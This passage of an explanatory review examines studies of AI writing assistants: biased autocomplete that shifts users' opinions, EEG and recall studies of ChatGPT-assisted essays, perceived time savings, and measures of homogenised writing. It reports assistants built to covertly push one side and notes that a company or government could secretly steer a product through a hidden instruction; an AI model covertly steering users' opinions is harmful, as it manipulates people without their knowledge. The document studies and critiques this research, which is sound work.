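Several of the same researchers later worked with Sterling Williams-Ceci on two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help, and another had autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without autocomplete.

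Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics. The scale ran from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who had used the autocomplete were almost half a point closer to the AI's side than people who wrote alone, a difference of about an eighth of the scale's range. A half-point average difference could mean that half the group moved one step, or that one person in eight switched from a firm no to a firm yes. Small moves by many people seem more likely after a few minutes of writing.

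In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, took a liberal side on some topics and a conservative side on others. For example, if a participant writing about whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view," the assistant might suggest text saying that it should be, because the US constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

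With both measurements, the researchers can compare changes instead of final positions, as in the example of the school chatbot ban. The numbers below are invented. A higher score means an opinion closer to the side the assistant favours, so on some topics the researchers have to reverse the scale for both groups.

| Group | Weeks before | After writing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased assistant | 2.8 | 3.4 | +0.6 |
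| No assistant | 3.0 | 3.1 | +0.1 |

The estimated effect is

(3.4 − 2.8) − (3.1 − 3.0) = 0.5 points

Measuring only the assisted group's change would give 0.6, but 0.1 of that would have happened anyway, perhaps because of the news or because writing about a topic makes people reconsider it. Comparing only the final scores would give 0.3, because the assisted group happened to start further from the assistant's position. In the real experiment, the assisted group's opinions moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's did not shift.

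Measuring opinions beforehand also makes the estimate more precise if opinions are fairly stable. If people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of *r* and the same standard deviation σ, the change in their answers has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − *r*)). With a correlation of 0.8, that is 0.63σ, and detecting an effect of 0.2σ takes 160 people per group instead of 400. With a correlation below 0.5, subtracting the earlier answer adds more noise than it removes.

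### Reading the arguments, and being warned

The autocomplete shifted people's answers more than a list of arguments did in the group that read one. If people had changed their answers only because they learned new reasons to support testing, the list should have worked about as well. Information in list form therefore does not account for the whole shift.

The comparison does not show why the autocomplete had a stronger effect. Participants saw the list before writing, while the suggestions kept appearing as they wrote. People can skim a list, but a suggestion appears where they are looking and continues a sentence they have begun. The autocomplete group could also insert the AI's words with one key. To separate the effect of accepting suggestions from that of seeing them, researchers could show a randomly assigned group the same live suggestions without letting them accept any.

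In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," Mor Naaman, the senior author, told Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The wording could matter a lot. Naaman describes telling people that the AI would be biased, whereas Science News compares the message to the general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which doesn't identify the claims to distrust.

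The experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the warning. If the 1,097 people were split evenly into four groups (no assistant, assistant alone, assistant with a warning, assistant with a later explanation), each had about 274. By Lehr's formula, groups of that size are large enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.24 standard deviations, or a smaller one if the analysis uses the earlier survey. The result is good evidence that warnings do not remove a large shift in opinion, but weaker evidence that they have no effect.

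Another experiment found that warnings made little difference to what people did with AI text. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 669 British adults compare a paragraph they had written with an AI version that they were free to edit. Some first had to acknowledge a warning about AI's tendencies, such as making political opinions seem more extreme. These participants edited the AI version about as rarely as those who saw no warning, and preferred it to their own about as often. The experiment did not test whether participants' opinions changed.

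### People who accepted no suggestions

In the first experiment, about 30% of participants with autocomplete accepted none of its words, and Dolan reports that the shift occurred among them as well. If so, seeing suggestions may be enough to shift the opinions of people who don't accept them. But these participants chose to reject the suggestions rather than being assigned to do so. The control group presumably includes people who would have done the same, but researchers can't identify them for comparison because the control group saw no suggestions.

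Suppose the control group averages 3.0 on the question about testing. If offered suggestions, 70% of its members would have accepted them and 30% would have refused, but nobody knows who belongs to which group. Those who would have accepted average 2.85. Those who would have refused average 3.35, perhaps because people who already support testing have their own arguments ready. If the assistant has no effect on people who refuse its suggestions, the refusers in the assisted group will also average 3.35. Compared with the whole control group, they will appear to have moved 0.35 points.

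The error could also be in the opposite direction. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who probably disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so refusers may have started further from its side and moved more than the comparison shows. Measuring opinions beforehand, as in the second experiment, accounts for different starting points, but people who refuse suggestions may still differ in how easily they change their minds. The display-only assistant would solve both problems because chance would decide who could accept the text.

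### Judging suggestions instead of searching memory

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) propose a way suggestions could affect people who accept few of them. In standard theories of composition, a writer reads the task, searches her memory for something to say and puts it into words. Bhat and colleagues argue that live suggestions replace much of this search with a simpler judgment about whether she agrees with the suggested text.

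Nineteen people were interviewed immediately after writing about social media with an assistant that was either favourable to it or critical of it. Each session was replayed on screen to help the participant recall what they had been thinking. The resulting account has three stages. A suggestion first takes the writer's attention, often while she is still forming a thought. One participant said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The writer then decides whether to include the suggestion, and many people accepted anything they broadly agreed with or could not fault. Finally, she changes some words or adds an example from her own life, but usually keeps the main idea.

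One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Others argued against suggestions they disliked, so they still wrote about topics the assistant had raised. Participants generally felt in control because they could reject or change any sentence, although they could not choose which ideas the assistant suggested.

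Bhat and colleagues then looked for the same process in the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The average assisted writer took about 31% of the text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on screen for around 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session. People writing alone also pause, and under the same rule their pauses would have kept suggestions on screen for 72 seconds. Assisted writers probably spent the remaining 37 seconds or more reading and judging the suggestions.

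The topics in the essays followed the topics in the suggestions. Addiction and distraction, for instance, made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the essays written with it. When someone saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds of that topic appearing in the essay were about four times as high. Counting only the text that people typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high.

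These odds overstate the evidence for influence, because the assistant continued whatever people had already written. Someone who begins a sentence about addiction will get suggestions about addiction, and would have kept writing about it anyway. A better test would compare the topics people wrote about in their own words with the favourable assistant and with the critical one, since people were assigned to these at random. Bhat and colleagues describe their findings as not strictly causal. They also excluded about 17% of the assisted sessions and 9% of the unassisted ones, a larger difference than the Office of Population Affairs standard would allow.

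The interviews make the proposed process believable, but 19 people's descriptions of a replay cannot show how common that process is. The logs come from the 2023 experiment, so they help explain its result but are not a second test of it. Because the 2023 and 2026 papers also share several authors, a replication by a separate team would add more than another experiment by the same team.

### Whether the answers show a change of belief

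Random assignment supports the conclusion that the biased assistants changed people's survey answers. In the 2023 experiment, only 6% of participants dropped out, so dropout probably explains little of the difference. To conclude that the assistants changed beliefs, we must also assume that people answered sincerely, weren't merely matching their answers to their essays, and reported opinions that would outlast the session. Any of these assumptions could be false even though the experiment was sound.

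#### Guessing what the researchers want

Participants sometimes work out the purpose of a study and give the answers they think the researchers want. The first of the 2026 experiments included unrelated survey questions, which made its purpose harder to guess. In the 2023 experiment, only about 14% of people mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions when asked what the study was about. If they alone produced an average shift of 0.2 standard deviations across all participants, each would have had to move by about 1.4 standard deviations, which is a lot to attribute to a wish to please the researchers.

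Most people also did not seem to notice which side the assistant favoured. About three quarters of those who used it in the 2026 experiments called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, so they were probably not trying to agree with it. The failed warnings also suggest this, because telling people that the assistant was biased should have changed the behaviour of anyone choosing answers to suit the researchers, in one direction or the other. Deliberate cooperation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the shift.

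#### Staying consistent with the essay

Someone who has just argued for standardised testing may feel awkward about opposing it five minutes later. Williams-Ceci, quoted by Dolan, mentions this possibility, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, and a related one called self-perception, in which people work out what they think from what they have written. Someone who concludes from her essay that she supports testing now believes that she does, but she may still hold her old belief if she adjusted her answer to avoid looking inconsistent.

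The control groups do not rule out either explanation, because people who wrote alone had less biased essays to be consistent with. A shift among people who accepted no suggestions would not necessarily rule them out either. Suggestions may also affect what people write in their own words, as Bhat and colleagues propose, so someone who rejected every suggestion could still have written a more one-sided essay than they would have alone.

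To test the effect of consistency, researchers could have a random half of participants reread their essays just before the survey. If opinions shift more in that half, people are probably matching their answers to what they wrote.

#### Having one side's arguments fresh in mind

People asked about fracking tend to answer from the few considerations that come to mind rather than from a settled position. An assistant that has just shown them several arguments for one side affects which ones they think of. The list of arguments only partly controls for this. Its readers also saw one side's case, but less recently and probably with less attention.

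Researchers could test this simply by asking a random half of each group to write down the best arguments for the other side before giving their opinions. If the assisted group's shift disappears among those who do this, it depended on a temporary imbalance in what people could remember. Few people would call such a shift a new belief, but it could still matter if someone votes or signs a petition right after writing.

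### What a survey weeks later would add

A follow-up survey some weeks after the essay would help with all three problems, especially if it came from an apparently unrelated organisation. Participants would have less reason to please the original researchers, they would remember less of the essay, and one side's arguments would be less fresh in their minds. If their opinions were still shifted, that would be much better evidence of changed belief. If the shift had disappeared, the assistant might still have changed some people's minds for a few days.

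Dolan notes that the 2026 experiments measured only short-term effects, so they cannot show whether the shifts last or build up with repeated use. Research on other kinds of political influence gives some reason to expect them to fade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies of news media, social media and campaigns mostly find small effects that decay quickly. People in those studies did not write arguments themselves, and doing so might make a shift in opinion last longer or fade faster.

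Answering the immediate survey could itself make a shift last, because someone who has said she supports testing may remember that answer and repeat it. Researchers should therefore give the immediate survey to only a random half of each group, as Morehead and colleagues did with their test of lecture notes. If half of a shift of 0.2 remained after a month, detecting it would take 1,600 people per group, or 640 if opinions from before the essay correlated at 0.8 with the later ones.

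Naaman points out in Science News that swaying just 20,000 people in Pennsylvania may be enough to change an election result. For a writing assistant to do that, the shift in users' opinions would have to last until election day and affect how they vote. The experiments didn't measure either.

### Ordinary writing assistants

Jakesch and colleagues gave their assistant a strong bias to find out what such an assistant could do. Their result applies most directly to a company or government that secretly steers its product, which it can do with just a hidden instruction. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary assistants, whose suggestions may be balanced or may follow the user's own views.

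Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six unmodified models on Swedish political writing in the summer of 2026. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces. When the request did not call the proposal good or bad, ChatGPT wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the proposals. Grok gave only the supporting side in most of its responses on 50 proposals, and DeepSeek did so on 38. No model mostly opposed any proposal.

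Much of this support may come from the wording of the requests. One supposedly neutral request asked for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites arguments for only one side. On a scale from −2 to 2, the models other than Grok averaged 0.83 in favour of introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 in favour of repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. Those proposals are politically opposed, so the models seem to have supported whatever the request proposed. Grok was more consistent, scoring −0.46 on the first and 1.92 on the second. An AI model labelled all the responses, and Bruinsma and colleagues had not finished checking its labels against human ones.

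An assistant that follows its user's opinion might make people surer of what they already think, but it probably wouldn't move everyone towards one side. Studies that average everyone's position would miss this effect. If half the participants favour a proposal and half oppose it, and the assistant moves each of them 0.3 points further from the middle of the scale, the average stays the same. Researchers would need to measure how far each person is from the midpoint before and after writing. They would also need to compare the change with that of people who write without an assistant, since writing an essay may strengthen an opinion on its own.

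Studies disagree on whether unmodified assistants make people's writing more extreme or more neutral. In their main study, Röttger and colleagues had 1,501 British adults edit AI paragraphs based on their own opinions. Readers rated the writers' politics 4.5 points more extreme, on a 100-point scale, from these paragraphs than from ones the same people had written alone. The writers left 77% of the AI paragraphs unedited. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans write about whether money leads to happiness. Those who relied heavily on an assistant more often wrote neutral essays, but participants chose how heavily to use it, so the comparison was not randomised. Both results concern the text, and a writer may accept an essay that is bolder or more cautious than she is without changing her mind.

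The nearest direct test of opinions involved conversation instead of writing. In a preregistered experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, American voters discussed a policy issue with a language model. Models instructed to argue for one side moved opinions by more than 10 percentage points compared with uninstructed models. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect, and the confidence interval excluded the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. This is reason to doubt that ordinary assistants shift opinions as much as the biased ones did. But people may respond differently when the AI's text appears within their own writing, as the comparison between autocomplete and the list of arguments suggests.

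A conversation also makes it easier to see where an argument came from. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three chat experiments that, like the second of the 2026 autocomplete experiments, measured opinions before and after the conversation. Participants answered three questions per issue and were asked to explain any change in their own words. Studies of ordinary writing assistants could do both, because several questions give a steadier measure than one and the explanations might show whether someone repeats the assistant's argument as their own.

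## Measuring mental effort by brain recordings, recall and self-report

Writing with a chatbot usually takes less mental effort than writing alone. Researchers have tried to measure the difference by recording brain activity, asking people to quote their own essays, collecting ratings of effort and logging what people typed. A low reading on any of these may be good evidence that someone worked less, but it is weaker evidence that they will write worse later without the chatbot. In a study by Lira and colleagues, people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool pressed about a quarter as many keys as those who practised alone, yet later wrote better letters without it.

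### Essays written under an EEG cap

The best-known study of this kind is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab. It divided 54 people into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT as their only source, one could search Google without AI answers, and one had no tools. According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the participants were students aged 18 to 39 from five universities around Boston, and they had 20 minutes for each essay, on questions such as whether we should always think before we speak.

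Participants stayed in the same group for three sessions and had three new topics to choose from each time. Eighteen of them returned for a fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote alone and people who had written alone used ChatGPT. They all chose a topic they had already written about. The Google group had no fourth session. The study took four months.

Participants wore a cap of electrodes while they wrote. It recorded an electroencephalogram (EEG), the small voltage changes that brain activity produces at the scalp. Kosmyna and colleagues used the recordings to estimate connectivity, measured roughly by how well the signal at one electrode predicts the signal at another a moment later. They calculated this separately in each direction between electrodes, and for several frequency bands (ranges of slower or faster rhythms, such as alpha and beta).

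Brain connectivity was strongest in the group without tools, weaker in the Google group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. Fifteen of the 18 ChatGPT users failed to quote correctly from the essay they had just finished, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups, according to figures reproduced in *Seriously?*, a critical blog post on neonvagabond.xyz. Half of the ChatGPT group claimed full ownership of their essays, and the group's sense of ownership was lower than that of the other two.

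The chat records help explain these results. According to the same post, participants asked ChatGPT to write the essay 97 times, asked for guidance 43 times and discussed the topic 39 times. Kosmyna and colleagues describe the group's work as mostly copying and pasting by the third session. The study therefore mainly compares people who wrote an essay with people who had one written for them, so it is not surprising that their brain recordings differed.

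### What the researchers claimed, and what they asked journalists not to claim

Kosmyna and colleagues also claimed an effect that lasts beyond the writing itself. They named it "cognitive debt", which suggests that saving effort now leaves users worse off later. The first version of the paper refers to "a likely decrease in learning skills" and concludes that over four months the ChatGPT group did worse than the group without tools in brain activity, language and scores. The abstract on the project page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT* is softer. It calls the study preliminary and proposes "to explore further any potential changes in learning skills", but still concludes that ChatGPT users did worse at every level.

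*FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* (Kosmyna and Hauptmann, 2025) says "No!" to the question of whether language models make people "dumber", and asks journalists to avoid the terms "brain rot", "harm", "damage", "brain scans" and "terrifying findings" as well. Kosmyna told Scientific American that the study could not show whether habitual chatbot use changes thinking in the long term.

Some outlets ignored these requests. In September 2026, the headline of Betts (2026), *Scientists Scanned ChatGPT Users' Brains In A Groundbreaking Study*, went on to call the results "horrifying". The requests were sensible, but the alarm came partly from the study's own wording. The paper's title includes "accumulation of cognitive debt" and its abstract mentions a likely loss of learning skills, which can lead readers to think of lasting harm.

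Kosmyna and Hauptmann wrote in 2025 that peer review of the study had begun and could take up to two years. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, still described the study as a preprint in September 2026. No other team appears to have published a replication with brain recordings.

### Too few people and too many tests

The most detailed criticism is *Commentary on Kosmyna* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026), which praises the dataset but argues that the original paper reads too much into it, partly because the sample is small. The commentary calculates that a study with three groups and four measurements per person needs about 159 participants.

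The figure of 159 assumes a medium-sized difference between the groups, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.5 if there were only two groups, and a correlation of 0.5 between one person's sessions. It also assumes 95% power. For the more usual 80%, the same formula gives about 100 people. The study had 54, so it was too small by that standard too, though by less, and its chance of detecting such a difference was roughly even. Some comparisons were much smaller. Stanković and colleagues note that several graphs of single essay topics are based on two to four essays per group.

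The number of tests is a bigger problem. Time reports that the cap recorded from 32 regions. Each of 32 electrodes can have a link to any of the other 31, which gives

32 × 31 = 992 directed pairs

If two groups truly differed on none of the 992 pairs, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about 50 "significant" differences (992 × 0.05), with about half favouring each group. The paper reports results for at least four frequency bands, so comparing two groups would take at least 3,968 tests and produce at least about 198 false positives.

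Fifty false positives is only the average. Nearby electrodes pick up overlapping signals, so false positives tend to occur together, and one or two unusual participants could produce a hundred in one sample when the next has hardly any. A cluster of arrows pointing the same way on a scalp map is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

Kosmyna and colleagues report correcting for this with a false discovery rate correction, which aims to keep false positives to a small share of the significant results. In the usual version, researchers rank all the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the one at rank *k* with 0.05 × *k*/992. If only one pair stood out, it would need a p-value below about 0.00005 to pass. If the researchers applied this correction to every pair, most of their significant connections are probably real differences.

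Stanković and colleagues could not tell whether the researchers had corrected for multiple comparisons. The researchers' paper mentions correction "when multiple comparisons were involved" but does not give a corrected significance level, and it compares p-values with the ordinary threshold of 0.05. It also mentions a limit of 1,000 analyses without explaining how the researchers chose which to run. The limit may have a harmless explanation, since it is just high enough to include all 992 pairs in one band, but it would not cover four bands.

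Kosmyna and colleagues could largely settle this with their existing data by shuffling the group labels repeatedly and counting how often the shuffled groups show as many significant connections as the real ones. Each person's recording stays intact when the labels are shuffled, so the test accounts for overlap between electrodes.

### Why fewer connections need not mean less thinking

In this paper, a "significant connection" is a link that was significantly stronger in one group than in another. Even if the difference in connectivity is real, a group with few significant connections could still have had many strong connections.

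Suppose group A has stronger links than group B on 40 pairs of electrodes, by 1 unit each, and group B has stronger links on 10 pairs, by 4 units each. All 50 differences are significant, and the other 942 pairs are identical. Group A has the stronger connection on more pairs, 40 to 10, but total connectivity is the same in both groups. Stanković and colleagues recommend reporting effect sizes, which would have shown this.

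The counts also don't fully support the claim that connectivity "systematically scaled down" with the amount of help. Stanković and colleagues find a larger number of significant connections in the beta band for the ChatGPT group than for the group without tools, and stronger connectivity with ChatGPT than with Google in some bands.

Even total connectivity would not measure thinking. Kosmyna told Scientific American that more of it could mean deeper engagement, inefficient thinking or overload. The paper's summary table attributes the fall in the ChatGPT group's connectivity in the third session to a familiar setup and "neural efficiency", but the paper treats lower connectivity than in the other groups as a sign of weaker engagement. Both readings could be right, but the recording alone cannot show whether a fall reflects efficiency or disengagement.

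The groups also used their hands and eyes differently. Someone who writes alone types for much of the 20 minutes, while someone who pastes an essay mostly reads. *You deserve better brain research*, from the podcast Change, Technically, recommends a paper that uses the same connectivity measure to study imagined movement, so planning to type could plausibly affect the measure. Kosmyna and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not divide the task into stages such as finding ideas and writing sentences. Comparing the groups only during typing, or only during reading, would remove some of the difference in activity.

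### The fourth essay

Only the fourth session could show an effect that outlasts the tool, because former ChatGPT users then wrote without it. Kosmyna and colleagues emphasise that these people had weaker alpha and beta connectivity than the group without tools had at its peaks in the second and third sessions. But their summary table also reports that former ChatGPT users had higher connectivity than the group without tools had in its first session.

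It is unclear which comparison is fairer. By the third session, people without tools had already written two essays alone while wearing the cap, whereas the former ChatGPT users' unaided essay was their first. Their brain activity shows no deficit when compared with other people's during a first unaided essay. But they had already worn the cap three times and knew the topic, which may have raised their connectivity.

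The writers' essays got high scores from both the teachers and the AI judge, although the wording was less distinctive and included phrases from the earlier ChatGPT essays. So in the only session that tested unaided writing after ChatGPT use, low brain connectivity accompanied high marks. The marks don't prove that the writers had lost nothing, because the writers could reuse what ChatGPT had supplied earlier. But the marks do contradict the idea that low connectivity is a reliable sign of poor writing.

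Repeating the topics makes every result from this session hard to interpret. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that returning to an old topic may draw on different mental resources from starting a new one. Green was also surprised that people who moved from writing alone to using ChatGPT showed more connectivity. These participants may have been comparing ChatGPT's text with an argument they had already worked out, or the increase may be noise.

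No group kept its original tool for the fourth session, so the effect of switching tools can't be separated from the effect of repetition. Only 18 of the 36 people in the two eligible groups took part, and they may have differed from those who did not. If the 18 split evenly, each group had nine people, which by Lehr's formula is enough to reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more.

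Inconsistent reporting adds to the uncertainty. Stanković and colleagues found that the paper's results section gives former ChatGPT users the better quotation score in session four, while the discussion gives it to the people who had switched to ChatGPT. One graph refers to a group that moved from no tools to Google, but the study had no such group. The paper also mentions 55 people who completed the study but analyses 54, without explaining the exclusion. The last two may be slips, but the first reverses a result about how well people remember their work once they stop using the tool.

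A better fourth session would use new topics and randomly assign half of each group to switch conditions and half to stay. Researchers could then check whether people with low brain connectivity in the first three sessions write worse alone in the fourth. Detecting a modest correlation of 0.3 between connectivity and writing quality would take about 85 people who write the final essay alone.

### Quoting an essay and feeling that one wrote it

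The quotation result is much clearer than the EEG result. The gap between the ChatGPT group and each of the others was 72 percentage points, with an uncertainty of only about 22 points either way, even with 18 people per group. It is less clear what this gap shows about memory.

Suppose the student on the public policy course pastes a chatbot's essay on congestion charging, skims it once and cannot quote a sentence. This wouldn't show that the chatbot had impaired her memory, because she would probably also fail after skimming the same essay in a newspaper. People tend to remember material they have produced better than material they have only read, which psychologists call the generation effect. Someone who composes a sentence chooses the words, rereads them and perhaps changes them, while someone who pastes it may not have read it at all.

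The Google group's results fit this explanation. They used an outside tool but wrote their own sentences, and they quoted as accurately as people with no tools. If recall fell with every increase in outside help, they should have done somewhat worse, though a small drop might not show up in a group of 18.

To test memory itself, researchers could give everyone the same unfamiliar passage after the essay and ask them to quote from it. To measure how much of the gap comes from not composing the essay, they could add a group that spends the 20 minutes reading someone else's essay. If these readers quote as poorly as the ChatGPT users, not composing the essay would be enough to explain the gap, without any effect of ChatGPT on memory.

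Recall of exact wording is also a poor measure of understanding. A student can explain why a charge would hurt low-paid commuters without recalling her sentence about it, or recite a sentence she doesn't understand. Stanković and colleagues point out that the interviewers asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test, but that the paper does not report the answers. ChatGPT's sentences may also have been longer and harder to memorise.

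The first interview probably changed the later ones too. Participants had an interview after every session, so from the second session they had reason to expect to be asked for a quote and could memorise a line. The summary table mentions the ChatGPT group's poor quoting only for the first session.

Felt ownership has a similar weakness. Someone who says that half of an essay is hers may be accurately describing how she made it. Stanković and colleagues raise this objection to the paper's phrase "diminished sense of cognitive agency", since the interviewers had asked about authorship. Ownership may matter in other ways, such as in whether a student will defend her essay in class. But feeling little ownership of a pasted essay is not evidence that she has become less able to write one.

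### Giving advice after learning from AI or from the web

In experiments cited by Cash and colleagues, Melumad and Yun (2025) used a more demanding behavioural test than quoting. People learned about a practical topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, from either an AI summary or ordinary web links, then wrote advice to a friend without help. Writing good advice requires choosing what matters and explaining it, which is closer to what teachers mean by understanding.

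The AI group's advice was shorter, less helpful and less original. In one experiment both groups received the same facts, so better information on the web doesn't fully explain the difference. Melumad and Yun argue that people who read several sources have to connect them, whereas a summary presents them already connected.

The AI group also felt less invested in what they wrote, so their advice may have been shorter because they left out things they knew. To help separate what people knew from how much they were willing to write, a study could pay a random half of each group for advice that readers rate as useful, or ask everyone a fixed set of questions after they give their advice.

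The AI group also spent less time learning, and that alone may explain why they learned less. To test this, researchers could require a random half of each group to study for ten minutes and let the others stop when they liked. If the AI group learned less only among people who could stop early, the difference would be due to stopping early.

Unlike brain recordings, the advice test measures unaided performance, but only on the topic people had just studied. To test a general ability to explain things, researchers would have to give everyone the same notes on a new subject and ask for advice based on them.

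### Workers' reports of their own thinking

Surveys can reach people doing their ordinary jobs, which experiments seldom do. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues (2025), in which frequent use of generative AI was associated with a self-reported fall in mental effort. Workers said they had shifted from "doing" tasks to "overseeing" them. The 319 workers described 936 occasions when they had used AI. They reported thinking less critically when they trusted the AI more, and more critically when they were confident in their own ability.

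Each worker supplied about three of the 936 occasions, so the answers are not independent. If answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.3, for example, the 936 answers would carry about as much information as 590 answers from different people. That is still plenty for estimating an average, but it is harder to establish what the answers mean.

A worker who rates how much effort AI saved has to estimate how much the task would have taken without it. She may also count only the work she notices. Checking a report for errors can take as much judgment as drafting it but feel easier, and if she skips the checking, she will have no memory of that effort to report.

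The link with trust has at least three possible explanations. Trust may make people less careful, people may trust AI more on easy tasks that need little thought, or some people may dislike thinking hard and therefore welcome AI. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Its results usefully describe how work feels, but they do not show how these workers would write without AI. The term "overseeing" also suggests testing how well people find mistakes in a draft.

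### How much time AI seems to save

People's judgments about time can be checked against a clock, and they are poor where AI is involved. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 1,237 American adults. Of these, 401 predicted how long 24 short tasks would take, and 836 did the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o. The tasks ranged from naming an Olympic medallist to summarising an article and editing a text, and none took more than about five minutes.

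People expected AI to save them 68.5 seconds per task on average, but it saved about 8 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their predictions for working alone were accurate to within about three seconds, while tasks with AI took 58 seconds longer than predicted. AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. On one logic problem, people expected AI to save more than two minutes, but they took almost two minutes longer with it.

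People who used AI rated their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who didn't, even though they took about as long. Time and rated effort had a correlation of only 0.26, so one explained about 7% of the variation in the other. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake easier work for faster work. That would also fit an experiment they cite by Becker and colleagues, in which AI slowed software developers by 19% although the developers had expected it to speed them up.

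The predictions and the times came mostly from different people, so the study shows the average error but not how wrong any individual was. Yu and colleagues did not control for how motivated people were. AI might also save a meaningful amount of time with a newer model or on a task that takes an hour without it. Researchers studying writing should time people instead of asking them, and should not treat minutes as a measure of effort, since an hour with a chatbot and an hour without one may involve very different amounts of work.

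### What keystroke and chat logs can add

A keystroke log records and times each key press, deletion, pause and paste. A chat log records what the writer asked for and received. Together they can show whether a student drafted her own argument before opening the chatbot, even if she does not remember or would rather not say. They cannot show why she paused, since ten seconds without typing could mean she was planning a paragraph, reading a suggestion or looking at her phone.

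Yu and colleagues used timestamps to divide each AI-assisted task into writing the prompt, waiting for the model and dealing with its answer. Waiting took only about three seconds. On the logic problem, people spent 114 seconds longer on the answer than on the prompt because, as the chats showed, GPT-4o's explanations were long and hard to follow. The total time would not have shown which stage caused the delay. The log also showed that people copied 18.5% of prompts straight from the instructions. Those who did this reported slightly less effort but did not finish significantly faster.

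Logs are more informative when researchers know which suggestions users should accept. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students in a data science course wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. Four were sound, and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references or an irrelevant source of data. The main comparison covered 129 students in two groups. One group only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the other also had to write down their reasons.

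| Condition | Accepted sound suggestions | Accepted flawed suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 81% | 65% | 16 points |
| Decision with written reasons | 86% | 41% | 45 points |

The share of suggestions that students accepted fell from about 73% to 64%, which would look like a slight drop in reliance on AI in a log that recorded nothing else. Having to give reasons had a larger effect on which suggestions they accepted, nearly tripling the gap between acceptance rates for sound and flawed ones. Students were randomly assigned to give reasons or not, so the requirement caused the improvement, although many of the reasons were superficial. The same measure could show whether writers' judgment deteriorates over a year with an assistant, provided that researchers plant new flaws each time and the writers don't learn to look for them.

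Most evidence that logs predict later unaided work comes from subjects other than writing. *PAUSE* describes a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily answer, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they had retained. Nobody assigned these students to use ChatGPT, and other things changed over the same decade, so the declines may have had other causes. But because the later questions were supervised, the analysis links reduced practice to worse unaided performance. An equivalent study of writing would record students' keystrokes for a term and then have them write a supervised essay on a new topic.

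## Changes in style and ideas, in the text and in the writer

Keystroke logs and brain recordings measure one writer at a time, but some effects of an assistant can be seen only by comparing many writers. If all forty students on a public policy course ask the same chatbot about congestion charging, each may hand in a better essay, but the essays may all make the same three arguments. Researchers use the term homogenisation when texts or ideas by different people become more alike.

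The claim that AI makes writing more alike can mean two things. The first is that texts written with AI resemble each other more than texts written without it. To test this, researchers randomly assign people to write on the same topics with or without an assistant, then compare how similar the texts are within each group. The second is that people who have used AI write more alike even when they no longer have it. Because this claim is about the writers, it needs a withdrawal test, in which they write on a new topic without the assistant.

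### Measuring how alike two texts are

The simplest measures count shared words. One common score, Rouge-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in two texts, ignoring words in between, and scales its length by the length of the texts. Researchers can also count how many of the five-word phrases in a set of essays are distinct.

Two essays can make the same point in different words, so researchers also use embeddings. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts about similar things tend to get similar lists. If *a* and *b* are the lists for two texts, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

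cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

If each text were represented by only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. The scores have no natural unit, and unrelated texts may score 0.2 with one embedding model and 0.7 with another, so the scores are mainly useful for comparisons within a study.

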